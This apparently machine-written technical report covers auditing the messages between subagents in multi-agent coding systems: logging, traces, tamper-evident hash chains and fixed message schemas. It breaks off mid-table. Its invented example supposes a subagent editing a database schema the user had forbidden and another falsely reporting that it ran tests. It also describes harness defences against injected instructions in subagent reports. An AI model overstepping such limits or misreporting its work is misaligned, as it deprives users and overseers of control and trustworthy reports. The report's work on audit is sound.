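# Auditing the messages between subagents in a coding system

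## How subagents in a coding system pass messages

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a program's files, run commands and check the results, continuing until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Many coding systems now use several agents. A main agent splits the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support this arrangement, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents coordinate largely by writing to each other in ordinary prose, so a fault in the finished program can start with a message that no person read. Auditing the messages means finding out what the agents told each other and whether it caused the fault.

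### Agents, contexts and the harness

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works only from its context, the text it receives for each call, which includes instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files it has opened, and the output of commands. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. When the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs the test and adds the result to the context for the next call. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), which announced that outside developers could use the Codex harness as a hosted service, lists managing context, using tools and coordinating subagents among a harness's jobs. The harness also delivers messages and stores logs, and is therefore where an auditor would look first. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness as open source, so developers can read the code that does these jobs.

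The main agent is called the orchestrator. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the task, and it has its own context. The agent that starts a subagent gives it instructions in a delegation message, and the subagent sends back a report of what it did or found. A model writes both messages, and each is normally much shorter than the context the model worked from, so some of that context is left out.

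Subagents are useful partly because their messages leave things out. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the agent's context (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and the agent then reasons less well about the fault. A subagent can do the lookup and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. A subagent can likewise keep a coding agent from carrying thousands of lines of test output through the rest of its work.

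The other main reason to split work among subagents is to do it in parallel. Several subagents can explore different parts of a codebase at once, or investigate different explanations of the same bug. OpenAI presents this chiefly as a gain in speed. Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness, and that a multi-agent system often takes longer overall because it does much more computation. In Anthropic's own testing, such systems used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to duplicated context, coordination messages and summaries for handoffs, which are transfers of unfinished work or findings through a shorter text. In one experiment with separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic also reports seeing teams work for months on elaborate multi-agent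 designs, then find that better instructions to a single agent did as well.

### A login feature with two time units

This report uses one invented example throughout. A user asks a coding system to make login sessions expire after 30 minutes, but says it must not change the database schema until the migration test passes. The schema defines the database's tables and columns. A migration is a script that moves existing data to a new schema, and the test checks that no data is lost in the move.

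The orchestrator splits the job between two subagents. The server subagent writes code that gives each session a lifetime and rejects expired sessions. The client subagent writes the browser code that logs users out when their session expires. The server code measures the lifetime in seconds and sends the browser the number 1800. The browser code uses JavaScript timers, which count in milliseconds, so it treats 1800 as 1.8 seconds. Users are logged out almost as soon as they log in.

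Each subagent tests its half using its own unit, the tests pass, and it accurately reports that its half works. No message says anything false about the unit, because none mentions it. Anthropic considers it reasonable to split frontend and backend work if there is a well-defined API contract, meaning an agreed description of what the two halves send each other, but the contract here doesn't specify the unit.

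The condition about the schema raises a separate difficulty because the server has to store each session's expiry time, and the obvious place is a new database column. The user has forbidden adding one for now and has said when the ban lifts. The server subagent will know about the ban, or when it lifts, only if that information reaches its context.

### One message through OpenAI's system

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide for the GPT-5.6 models, has enough detail to follow a delegation message from end to end. When a developer turns the feature on in a request, the main agent, named `/root`, can start subagents. Each agent's name records its ancestry, so `/root/reviewer/tester` is a tester started by the reviewer, which `/root` started. By default, three subagents can be active at once, with no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents a run creates.

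The agents coordinate through six actions. In the table below, a turn is one stretch of an agent's work, from the input that starts it until the agent stops.

| Action | Effect | Possible use in the login example |
|---|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and assigns its first task | Start `/root/server` and `/root/client` |
| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a turn | Give the client subagent the name of a field the server sends |
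| `followup_task` | Assigns more work to an existing subagent and starts or resumes its turn | Have the server subagent run the migration test |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the calling agent's mailbox | Hold the orchestrator until a report arrives |
| `interrupt_agent` | Interrupts another agent's turn but keeps its context | Stop the server subagent if it edits the schema too early |
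| `list_agents` | Returns the tree, each agent's status and its last task message | See which half is still under way |

Suppose the orchestrator delegates the client half. It calls `spawn_agent` with a task name, the text of the delegation message and a setting named `fork_turns`, which controls how much of the orchestrator's context the child inherits. OpenAI's sample call sets this to "all". In the login task, the child can read the user's own words about the schema if it inherits the whole conversation, but only the orchestrator's version if it inherits none of it.

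OpenAI's servers, not the developer's application, carry out the call and return the new agent's full path, here `/root/client`. The subagent then receives a short header with the message type (NEW_TASK), recipient and sender, followed by a payload containing the delegation message. Later messages from other agents arrive in the same form, with the type MESSAGE.

If the client subagent needs a tool that the developer's application provides, the application runs the tool and returns the output. The subagent may also start its own subagent, such as `/root/client/tester`. Each transfer of information from one agent to another is a hop, so two agents can reword a user's requirement before it reaches the tester. When the client subagent writes its final response, the system immediately delivers the text to its parent, the orchestrator, as a FINAL_ANSWER. The orchestrator reads it along with the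 server subagent's report and writes the reply to the user.

The system logs each action and its result as separate items linked by a shared identifier. It also puts each message in its own item, which lists the author and recipient. The developer can use these items to see who wrote to whom, although OpenAI encrypts the message text.

A log entry for a message doesn't prove that the recipient read it or acted on it, because `send_message` does not wake its recipient. A correction can sit in the queue of an agent that has already stopped. The system also compacts each agent's context separately as it fills up, replacing earlier material with something shorter, so the client subagent may no longer have the exact wording of its instructions when it writes the logout timer. Every agent in the tree has the same tools, so the server subagent can alter the schema as easily as the orchestrator can.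 Unless the developer has added another barrier, the only safeguard against this is an instruction in the server subagent's context.

OpenAI's newer Agents API, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, works similarly but gives the actions different names. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task. It also warns that coordination records can omit message content and that the live event stream is not a full transcript, though developers can check saved records of each subagent's history. The main agent and its subagents share one set of files, so they can affect each other without sending messages.

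OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference documentation for this interface, describes what each record holds. A request to start a subagent includes the identity of the agent that made it, the task text in plain or encrypted form, and the requested model and reasoning effort. A message includes its sender, recipient and status. A command record includes the command, its exit code and, where available, its output. OpenAI explains how to trace a command back to the agent that ran it. For the login fault, these command records could be as useful as the messages, since they would show which tests the client subagent ran before it reported success.

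### Subagents and teams in Claude Code

In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's list, this context contains the subagent's own standing instructions, a delegation message that Claude writes, the project's instruction files (named CLAUDE.md), a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any skills (reusable instructions) that the subagent's definition preloads. The list does not include the conversation with the user or the files Claude has already read. Even when a user addresses a particular subagent by name, the full message goes to Claude, which uses it to write the subagent's task prompt.

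Whether the schema condition reaches the server subagent depends on where the user put it. A rule in CLAUDE.md reaches most subagents word for word, though two built-in ones for searching and planning skip the file. A rule typed into the conversation reaches the server subagent only if Claude writes it into the delegation message. If a subagent would otherwise miss a rule, Anthropic advises restating it in the prompt that asks Claude to delegate.

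The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far. Forks are on by default in current versions, and Claude can start one without being asked. A server subagent that ran as a fork would have the user's exact wording, but that wording doesn't specify the time unit, so two forks could still use different units.

However a subagent starts, its tool calls stay in its own context and only its final report goes back. The harness scans the report before Claude reads it. If the text imitates the harness's own markings, the scan inserts a backslash to neutralize it. The scan also puts a warning line above some reports that look like instructions or mention permission settings. A report that returns as a subagent's result also gets a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. The text Claude receives can therefore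 differ slightly from the text the subagent wrote, and a careful log would include both. Claude Code already saves the subagent's side by writing each subagent's transcript to a separate local file, which it keeps for 30 days by default.

Subagents can start subagents of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation. Those that Claude has named can also message each other directly. Each gets a list of the other named agents when it starts, but agents that Claude names later are not added to it. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary instructions, including changes partway through its task, but no agent's message can count as the user's approval.

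Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, in which a lead session starts teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context. Teammates claim work from a shared task list and message one another by name. Each has a mailbox file on the user's machine, and the harness counts a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's file. A new teammate gets the project's instruction files and a prompt from the lead, but none of the lead's conversation. When a teammate finishes, the harness sends the lead a notification that includes the teammate's final answer.

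Anthropic labels teams experimental and turns them off by default. When they are on, most subagents that Claude names in an interactive session launch as teammates, so a team can form when nobody asked for one. The mailboxes make a poor archive because Claude Code deletes the directory that holds them when the session ends.

The industry has not settled on a vocabulary. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) cites an October 2026 consultation in which the UK's data protection regulator distinguished subagents from members of a team. In the regulator's usage, subagents work for an orchestrating agent and may share its session. Each team member instead has its own context, tools or permissions, and can communicate with the user as well as with other members. *Agent team* also describes a system with no orchestrator, in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a 100,000-line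 C compiler. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a text file in a shared folder.

The number of channels an auditor has to read depends on which agents can write to each other. If five subagents exchange messages only with an orchestrator, there are five channels, and the orchestrator is at one end of each. If all six agents can write to each other, there are fifteen, and the client and server subagents could agree on a time unit, or fail to, without the orchestrator seeing it. Direct messages might have saved the login feature, since the client subagent could have asked the server subagent which unit it used. But current models handle such exchanges less well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must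 treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

### What an audit has to establish

When the user complains about being logged out, someone has to trace the fault back to the messages, which requires answering four questions.

1. What did each agent send? For the login feature this means the two delegation messages, the two reports and anything the subagents wrote to each other, in the wording that actually arrived and in the right order.

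2. Did the message match what its sender had been told? The orchestrator's message to the server subagent has to be set against the user's request. "Do not change the schema" drops the condition that lifts the ban, and "change the schema once the tests pass" might let the wrong test lift it. A subagent's report has to be set against the output of the commands it ran.

3. What did the receiver do with it? The server subagent may have had the schema condition in its context and added the column anyway. The orchestrator may have had a report that gave the lifetime in seconds and never compared it with the client's code. Answering this takes the receiver's later actions as well as its mail.

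4. Did the message cause the outcome? A message can be wrong and do no harm, for instance if it names a file that does not exist and the subagent finds the right one. The test is what would have happened otherwise. If the orchestrator had written "the lifetime is in seconds" to both subagents, would the login have worked?

The time unit example shows why the questions need to be asked separately. The program is broken even though every message about the unit may have arrived intact, matched what its sender knew, and led the receiver to do what it asked. The cause is an omission, so searching the messages for false statements won't find it.

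People who build and use these systems disagree about how much of these messages an operator should be able to see, and whether messages are the right place to look for faults. Some would record everything in readable form, since nobody knows beforehand which sentence will matter. *Regression*, a complaint ignatremizov filed with the Codex project, objects to encrypted messages because they remove a readable audit trail. Others would give every delegation message named fields, such as constraints and units, so that a missing unit shows up as an empty field. Sceptics would check the code instead and have the agents send fewer messages, because one test that logs in and waits two seconds would catch the fault regardless of what the agents wrote to each other. Still others think a provider may have good reason to withhold the text, leaving the operator with a record of which agents communicated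 and what they did.

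## The case for keeping a readable record of every message

Suppose the server subagent adds a database column for expiry times, which the user had forbidden until the migration test passed. The command records contain an edit to the schema file, a passing run of the session tests and a commit. Without the text of the orchestrator's delegation message, nobody can tell whether the orchestrator left out the ban, in which case the subagent did its job properly, or included it and the subagent ignored it. The first problem calls for a change in how the orchestrator delegates, and the second calls for a permission rule that keeps the subagent away from the schema.

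OpenAI (2026) makes a similar point about its own use of Codex. Ordinary security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection, but defenders must still work out why Codex did it and what the user wanted. When a security alert involves Codex, OpenAI has an AI triage agent read Codex's logs, including the user's original request, and report its analysis to the security team. For a subagent, the delegation message serves as the original request. Using a triage agent also partly solves the problem that nobody has time to read so many messages, since people need to look only at the runs it picks out.

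Keeping the full text instead of a summary matters most when an auditor is looking for something the messages left out. The logout timer failed because no message gave a unit. An auditor can confirm this only from the full text, because someone summarizing the messages with no reason to care about units would probably leave them out even if the originals had included them.

### One delegation, field by field

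A message's text alone doesn't show what the sender was working from or what the recipient did next, so a useful record includes other fields. The table below gives a complete record of the orchestrator's message to the server subagent in a run where the subagent added the forbidden column.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | run-7 | Groups all records that stem from one user request |
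| Message ID | m2 | Lets other records point to this message |
| Parent message ID | m1 | Identifies the message the sender was acting on, here the user's request |
| Sender | orchestrator | Shows who gave the order |
| Recipient | server | Shows who received it |
| Time | 2026-12-01, 10:02:14.120 UTC | Places the message before or after other events |
| Type | delegation | Separates orders from reports and other messages |
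| Full text | "Make login sessions expire after 30 minutes. Store each session's expiry time in the database and reject expired sessions. Send the lifetime to the browser." | Preserves the exact wording |
| Inherited context | ctx-3: project instruction files, none of the conversation | Shows what else the recipient could read when it started |
| Model version | The exact version that wrote the message | Lets a developer repeat the step with the same model |
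| Tool calls that followed | t14: edited the schema file; t15: ran the session tests, which passed | Shows what the recipient did |
| Commits that followed | 4be91d7 | Connects the message to the change in the program |

The auditor can settle the question about the schema from this record. The message contains a request to store expiry times in the database but omits the ban. The auditor also has to check the inherited context, which here held only the project's instruction files. If the ban isn't in those files, the subagent never saw it. The message also contains a request for a "lifetime" without a unit.

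The harness can't fill in the last two rows when it sends the message, because the tool calls haven't happened yet. It can put the message ID on each later tool call and commit, so that an auditor's software can collect those calls and commits. The record also needs both versions of any message that the harness altered on the way. The recipient's model version belongs in the records of the recipient's own work, and it can change during a run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's record of a finished subagent has one field for the model chosen at the start and another for the model that wrote the final response.

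A developer can use this record to test whether the missing ban caused the new column. The record alone doesn't prove it, since the subagent might have added the column even if the message had included the ban. To test this, the developer can restore the saved context, insert the ban into the message and run the same model again, ideally several times because its output varies.

The identifiers also let an auditor rebuild the tree of agents. Suppose the client subagent starts a tester of its own. The run then contains these messages, leaving out the final reply to the user:

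| Message | Parent | Sender | Recipient | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | none | user | orchestrator | request |
| m2 | m1 | orchestrator | server | delegation |
| m3 | m1 | orchestrator | client | delegation |
| m4 | m3 | client | tester | delegation |
| m5 | m4 | tester | client | report |
| m6 | m3, m5 | client | orchestrator | report |
| m7 | m2 | server | orchestrator | report |

Each delegation is a branch of the tree that connects its sender to its recipient. The orchestrator started the server and client subagents, and the client subagent started the tester. An auditor can trace an instruction's history by following the parent IDs from m4 back through m3 to m1, and can then compare three successive wordings of what the user wanted. Timestamps alone aren't enough for this because the two halves of the job run at the same time and their messages interleave. The parent field has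 to accept more than one value because the client's report answers the orchestrator and also draws on the tester's findings. If m3 is missing from the log, the parent IDs of m4 and m6 point to a message that isn't there, so the auditor can at least see that the log is incomplete.

### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

Software engineers had a similar problem before language models, because one click on a website can set off work on dozens of servers. They solved it with the trace, a linked record of everything that one request caused. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a database query, and holds a name, start and end times, its own ID, the ID of the trace and usually the ID of the span that started it. Software can draw the spans as a tree and show which operations took the most time or where an error began.

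Claude Code can produce traces of this kind. Each user prompt opens a top-level span, and every model call and tool call gets a span beneath it. Each tool span has two child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. Because Claude starts a subagent by calling a tool, the subagent's spans appear under that tool call. A full chain of delegation then appears as one trace, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software. Tracing is still in beta, and Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change.

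The tree of spans suits delegation better than conversation. If the server subagent sends the client subagent a correction, neither started the other, so the nesting of spans doesn't show the exchange. The trace needs an explicit link between the two spans, or a message record like the one above.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for traces, so that records from different programs can go into the same database. Its conventions for generative AI, which name the operations and fields developers should use, are still unfinished. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release of the wider standard from 1.37 to 1.41, including a reworked format for chat history and a new operation for workflows. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still classed as "Development"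 there in late August and that the repository had no official release, so there is no stable version of the current conventions to cite. This already affects people who keep logs. Anthropic points out that the field for tokens written to a cache has had two names, so a search that uses only one can miss records.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and invoking agents, invoking workflows and executing tools. An agent span can hold the agent's ID, name, description and version. The text that the project published before the move had no named operation for sending a message to an agent that was already running. A developer could record the first delegation as an agent invocation but would have to record a later correction as an ordinary tool call or invent a label for it.

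OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulations, and the need to give different people access to operational records and user data. A trace that follows this default shows that the server subagent ran for four minutes, but not what the orchestrator asked it to do.

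OpenTelemetry describes two other arrangements. A developer can put the text directly on the spans, which it recommends where the volume is manageable and privacy law either doesn't apply or is already satisfied, as in testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. Many engineers could then look at the timing of a run while only a few could open the messages. This answers most of the privacy objection and keeps the evidence, but the operator has to keep two stores consistent. If someone deletes the text or loses the reference, engineers can no longer get from the span to the message.

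Operators also control volume by sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. If they keep one run in a hundred at random, the run that a user complains about will usually be missing. Sampling individual messages is worse, because reconstructing the tester's instructions takes three messages. If the system keeps each message independently with probability 0.1, it keeps all three in only one run in a thousand. Operators can instead wait until a run ends and keep every run that failed, but the login run looks like a success because both subagents' tests passed. OpenTelemetry recommends that software pass the message text to a developer's upload routine even when the sampler drops the span, so an operator can sample the timing data and still keep all the messages.

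### What logging systems capture, and what they miss

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that goes further than the standard logging defaults and records agents without changes to their code. When a program starts, the package replaces each chosen agent method with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" record, calls the original method, and then writes either a "complete" record with the duration or an "error" record. If the method's output contains a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper removes it from the answer and logs it separately.

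AgentTrace sorts its records into three groups. Operational records cover the agent's method calls. Cognitive records cover its exchanges with the language model, including prompts, answers and any visible reasoning. Contextual records cover its interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. Every record includes a unique ID, its group, the trace and span IDs, the time, the agent's name and a severity level. The package writes operational and cognitive records to append-only local files, and can export records as OpenTelemetry spans.

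The wrapper is the weak point for auditing delegation because it stores summaries of a method's arguments and results. If an orchestrator delegates by calling a method, its message is one of those arguments, so the summary can omit a condition about the schema. The record of the recipient's prompt might preserve that text, but the shared fields don't name a sender and a recipient, so someone would have to match the sender's record to the recipient's. AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but report no experiments, so it is unclear how much the logging slows an agent down or how often the records would explain a failure.

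Existing logging methods record much of what each agent does locally but record interactions between agents less consistently, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares 16 of them as logging methods, by where they collect information, what they keep and how they get it. A method can collect at the level of the whole run, the individual model or tool call, or the communication between agents and other components.

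They also explain why complete logs at both ends of an exchange are not enough. Suppose the orchestrator starts two client subagents, one for the website and one for the mobile app. The log contains the orchestrator's outgoing calls and each subagent's work, but it doesn't show which call started which subagent. If one subagent gets the timer wrong, the auditor has to guess which instructions it received. The survey cites some systems that preserve this connection. ReDel, for example, records the messages among agents that start other agents and the relationships this creates.

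Logs lack permissions and reasoning more often than inputs, outputs and timings. A log may show the server subagent's edit to the schema but not whether anybody authorised it. Some tools try to fill in missing reasoning later by having a model infer it from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this produces reasoning the agent never wrote, so an auditor should treat it as a hypothesis about the run.

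Operators face another difficulty when they combine logs from different systems. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format may still mean different things. Claude Code logs a subagent as completed when it finishes and returns its result, but a completed "wait" action in OpenAI's Agents API does not mean that a subagent has finished and returned its result. A converter that recorded both as "done" would put a false entry in the combined log.

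Developers can also collect evidence from outside the agent. The survey describes AgentSight, which monitors a program's encrypted network traffic and its activity in the operating system, so it doesn't depend on the agent's framework to report events. These records provide less context, because they can identify the process that changed a file but not necessarily the agent or instruction that caused the change. The survey found few methods that combine records from inside and outside the agent.

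### What Claude Code and Codex keep

Claude Code already stores much of this record in plain-text transcripts on the user's machine. Pearce shows in *Inside the subagent trace file* how to find a particular subagent's transcript, because the file name contains the subagent's ID and the folder is named after the parent session. According to Anthropic's documentation, messages from inside a subagent also include the ID of a parent tool call, so developers who run Claude Code from their own programs can link each message to that call directly.

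According to Anthropic, the transcripts record not only messages but everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. If the server subagent opens a configuration file that contains the database password, the transcript will contain the password too. It may also contain customers' names and email addresses when an agent reads real data to reproduce a bug. Claude Code doesn't encrypt the transcripts, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them.

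Anthropic suggests denying agents access to credential files, which keeps those secrets out of the log without weakening the audit. It also describes settings that shorten the storage period or stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. Operators can add redaction software, which finds likely secrets and personal data and replaces them before storage. Redaction will miss some secrets and remove some harmless text. It can also destroy the evidence of a fault. If the server subagent gives the client subagent an out-of-date access key, and the software replaces both the old key and the new one with "redacted", the auditor can't see that they differed. Replacing each secret with its own consistent label, such as KEY-1 and KEY-2, preserves the difference but lets anyone with the log see where a secret recurs.

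One person's logs take up little storage. Willison (2025) reported having 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs that October. He objected to the default of deleting logs after 30 days and gave a setting that postpones deletion for 274 years. Short retention limits the harm from a leak but makes faults that surface slowly harder to trace. If a migration damages records that the company uses only in its annual accounts, the messages behind it may have been deleted long before anyone notices.

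A company that wants one central archive has to export the data, and Claude Code's exports contain less than its local files. The export is off until someone configures it, and by default it omits prompts, responses and tool arguments. Turning on tool details adds the arguments, but the event for a finished tool call cuts off any value, including a delegation message, after 512 characters. That is roughly 80 or 90 words, so the cut could fall just before the sentence about the schema. A more detailed tracing mode, also in beta, raises the limit to 60 kilobytes by default.

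The record of subagents' reports has a different gap. Claude Code can attach the output of some tools to its traces, but not the output of the tool that starts subagents. An operator can capture the report by logging model responses, which records the text the subagent wrote. But the orchestrator may have received different text, because the harness can add a warning.

The most complete option stores the full request for every model call exactly as Claude Code sent it, except for hidden reasoning, which Claude Code always removes. The subagent's first request contains its instructions as they arrived, and the orchestrator's next request contains the report as it arrived. This is very close to what an auditor wants, but it takes the most storage because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 10 kilobytes, a 100-step conversation contains about 1 megabyte of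 text, but its saved requests add up to about 50 megabytes. An operator can avoid most of this repetition by storing each passage once and referring to it in later records. The messages between agents are only a small part of the total, so a company could keep them for years and delete the bulky tool output after a month, though it could then no longer check a report against the commands behind it.

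Exports can also fail without anyone noticing. By default, if the receiving server is unreachable, Claude Code keeps working and drops the records without showing an error. It sends traces and logs every five seconds, so a killed process loses any records it hasn't yet sent. AgentTrace also never stops an agent because of a logging failure, though it falls back to a local file. Letting agents continue suits developers who don't want a monitoring fault to halt their work. An operator who needs proof of every message would have to stop the agents whenever the log is unavailable.

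Codex can also export events through OpenTelemetry. OpenAI lists user prompts, tool approvals and refusals, tool results, use of outside tool servers, and network requests that Codex allowed or blocked. A separate setting controls whether prompt text is included, and OpenAI turns it on in its sample configuration. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform. OpenAI doesn't list messages between agents among the OpenTelemetry events, and its multi-agent system encrypts those messages.

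### Showing that nobody changed the log

A log is poor evidence if someone could have edited it after the fault was discovered. Anyone with the user's file permissions can alter Claude Code's transcripts, and so can a command that an agent runs with those permissions, unless a sandbox or another rule blocks it.

An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. How well this protects the records depends on what enforces the rule. AgentTrace only adds lines to its files, but another program on the same machine could still rewrite them. Immediately sending each record to a separate server that the agents can't control protects the records better.

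A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a small edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The chain works as follows:

1. The harness writes the first record, *r*₁, and computes its hash, *h*₁ = H(*r*₁).
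2. For each later record, it joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the two together, so *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ). The symbol ‖ means that one text follows the other.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone who doesn't control the log, such as another department or an outside auditor.
4. To check the log, the auditor recomputes all the hashes from the first record and compares the result with the copy held outside.

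Suppose that after the complaint a developer inserts the schema ban into m2 to make the subagent look at fault. This changes the hash of m2 and, because each hash depends on the one before it, every later hash through m7. The hash of m7 then no longer matches the outside copy. Without that copy, a developer who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash and hide the change. The copy also exposes a deletion from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but consistent chain. Records written since the last copy can still be altered without detection, so more frequent copies give better protection.

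The chain proves only that the records haven't changed since the harness sent the hash away. If the client subagent falsely reports that it tested the logout timer, the chain preserves that false report. The hashes will also match if the harness never recorded a message.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) addresses missing records by restricting how agents can act. Subagents can't change the system's shared data directly. They propose changes to a central component, which checks each proposal against fixed rules, then accepts or refuses it. Only that component writes to the log, and it writes exactly one entry for every decision. A refusal includes the rule the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the log contains every decision, provided the real software matches the mathematical model. For the login feature, the design would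 record a refused schema edit even though the database never changed.

The guarantee covers decisions about shared data. Sterling demonstrates it for healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws, where people can write the rules in advance. A coding task is harder to reduce to such rules. The proof also doesn't cover whether the log stays confidential or whether information from outside the system is recorded accurately, so a complete log could still contain a decision based on a false test result.

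Protection against tampering can conflict with privacy. If a message contains a customer's address and the company has to delete it, removing the record breaks the chain. The harness can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chained record, so that the company can delete the text and still verify the chain. If the text is short, someone could recover it from the hash by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Anthropic gives this reason for exporting the hash of a company's Claude Code settings only when an administrator asks for it. The harness can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to each message before hashing it and deleting that string along with the text. An auditor can then still see who sent the message, to whom and when, but can no longer find out whether it contained a bad instruction.

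## The case for fixed message formats

An auditor with a complete, unaltered log still has to read it. The orchestrator's message to the server subagent includes the sentence "Send the lifetime to the browser", and someone has to notice that it gives no unit. Ordinary software can't detect the missing unit because it treats the message as a string of characters. Supporters of fixed formats want the orchestrator to use a message schema, a set of named fields that every message of a given type must fill. A program called a validator could then find the empty unit field and return the message before the server subagent started work.

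Named fields also make old logs easier to search. After the login fault, an operator may want to find every other delegation that passed a number between two subagents without a unit. A database query on named fields can find them and gives the same answer each time, whereas a person or model searching free text has to read all the messages and may judge similar ones differently.

### From KQML to A2A

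Computer scientists worked on message formats for agents long before language models. In the early 1990s, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) gave programs a common way to exchange knowledge. Each message had an outer layer with a sender, a receiver and a performative, the kind of act the message carries out, such as asking a question or stating a fact. FIPA ACL, a standard from later in the decade, used a similar layer with types such as "inform", "request" and "refuse". With either format, a program could tell a request from a report without interpreting the content. FIPA ACL also had an optional field for the ontology, the vocabulary that defines the terms in the content.

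Language models can read ordinary prose, so developers who built agents on them had less need for such languages. In 2023, two research systems imitated a software company. ChatDev paired agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer and had them talk through each stage of the work, while MetaGPT's agents passed on structured documents, such as requirements and interface designs. Li, Liu and Liu (2026) observe in *VST* that many current systems impose a format on individual messages but lack a fixed record of the whole exchange that software could replay.

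Many current formats specify a message's metadata but leave its content free. The sample schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has eight message types, including "inform", "request" and "failure", and fields for the sender, the receiver and the message being answered. The content is a single field of natural language. OpenAI's messages also have headers above free text. Both formats would help an auditor rebuild the tree of agents but would not expose the missing unit.

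*CodeDelegator* (2026) also divides the content into parts. The delegating agent sends a directive, the inputs and a description of what to return, and the coding agent sends back a status, its outputs, a summary and any error details. In one example, the coding agent must return a table with no missing prices and all prices in US dollars. The currency is a unit, which is the kind of detail the login messages lacked.

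The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents delegate work to agents built by other teams or companies. A coding system under one operator doesn't need it internally, but the protocol shows what a widely supported standard specifies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's unit of work as a task object with an ID, a context ID that groups related tasks, a state, a history and the outputs. A task can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, the last four of which are final. A ninth value means the state hasn't been set.

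A2A treats a message to a finished task as an error, so the sender of a late correction would learn of the problem immediately. In OpenAI's system, the correction could sit unread in a queue.

The protocol requires much less of the content. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists a message's required fields as an ID, a role and a container for the content. The role shows only whether the sender requested the work or is doing it. The content can be text, a file, a link or any value in JSON, a common text format for named fields. A developer could put a detailed delegation schema in that JSON, but A2A doesn't require a goal, a constraint or a unit. It also lets agents keep their plans, prompts and tools private. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that production systems will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

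### A delegation and a report for the login feature

A schema could prevent the login fault only if it describes the work itself. The table below shows such a schema for the orchestrator's message to the server subagent. The harness adds the message ID, sender, recipient and time.

| Field | Value in the message to the server subagent | What a validator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make login sessions expire after 30 minutes | The field has an entry |
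| Binding constraints | "Do not change the database schema until the migration test passes." Protected files: `db/`. Lifts when `test_migration` passes | The quotation matches the user's request, and the files and test exist |
| Assumptions about interfaces | `session_lifetime`: whole number, in seconds, sent by the server to the browser | The unit is on an approved list and matches the one in the client subagent's message |
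| Files owned | `server/sessions/` | No other active subagent owns them |
| Evidence required | A passing run of `test_session_expiry` | The field names a test |
| Uncertainty | Unclear where to store expiry times without a new column | The field has an entry, even if it is "none known" |
| Authority to change the plan | Level 2: may change the method, but must ask before changing an interface or another agent's files | The level is on a fixed list |

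The constraint field uses a technique from *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which an orchestrator had to support every requirement with a quotation from the user's request. Software discarded any requirement whose quotation didn't appear in the request. Quoting the schema ban preserves the word "until", which a paraphrase could lose.

The condition that lifts the ban, the required evidence and the limits on authority resemble parts of the delegation records in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Each record includes the desired outcome, a condition for starting work, a test for completion, the scope and the permissions. Either agent can propose a change, but it takes effect only when both agree to a new version. Under that rule, the client subagent couldn't switch the interface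 to milliseconds on its own.

The server subagent's report answers the delegation field by field:

| Field | Value in the server subagent's report | Who fills it in |
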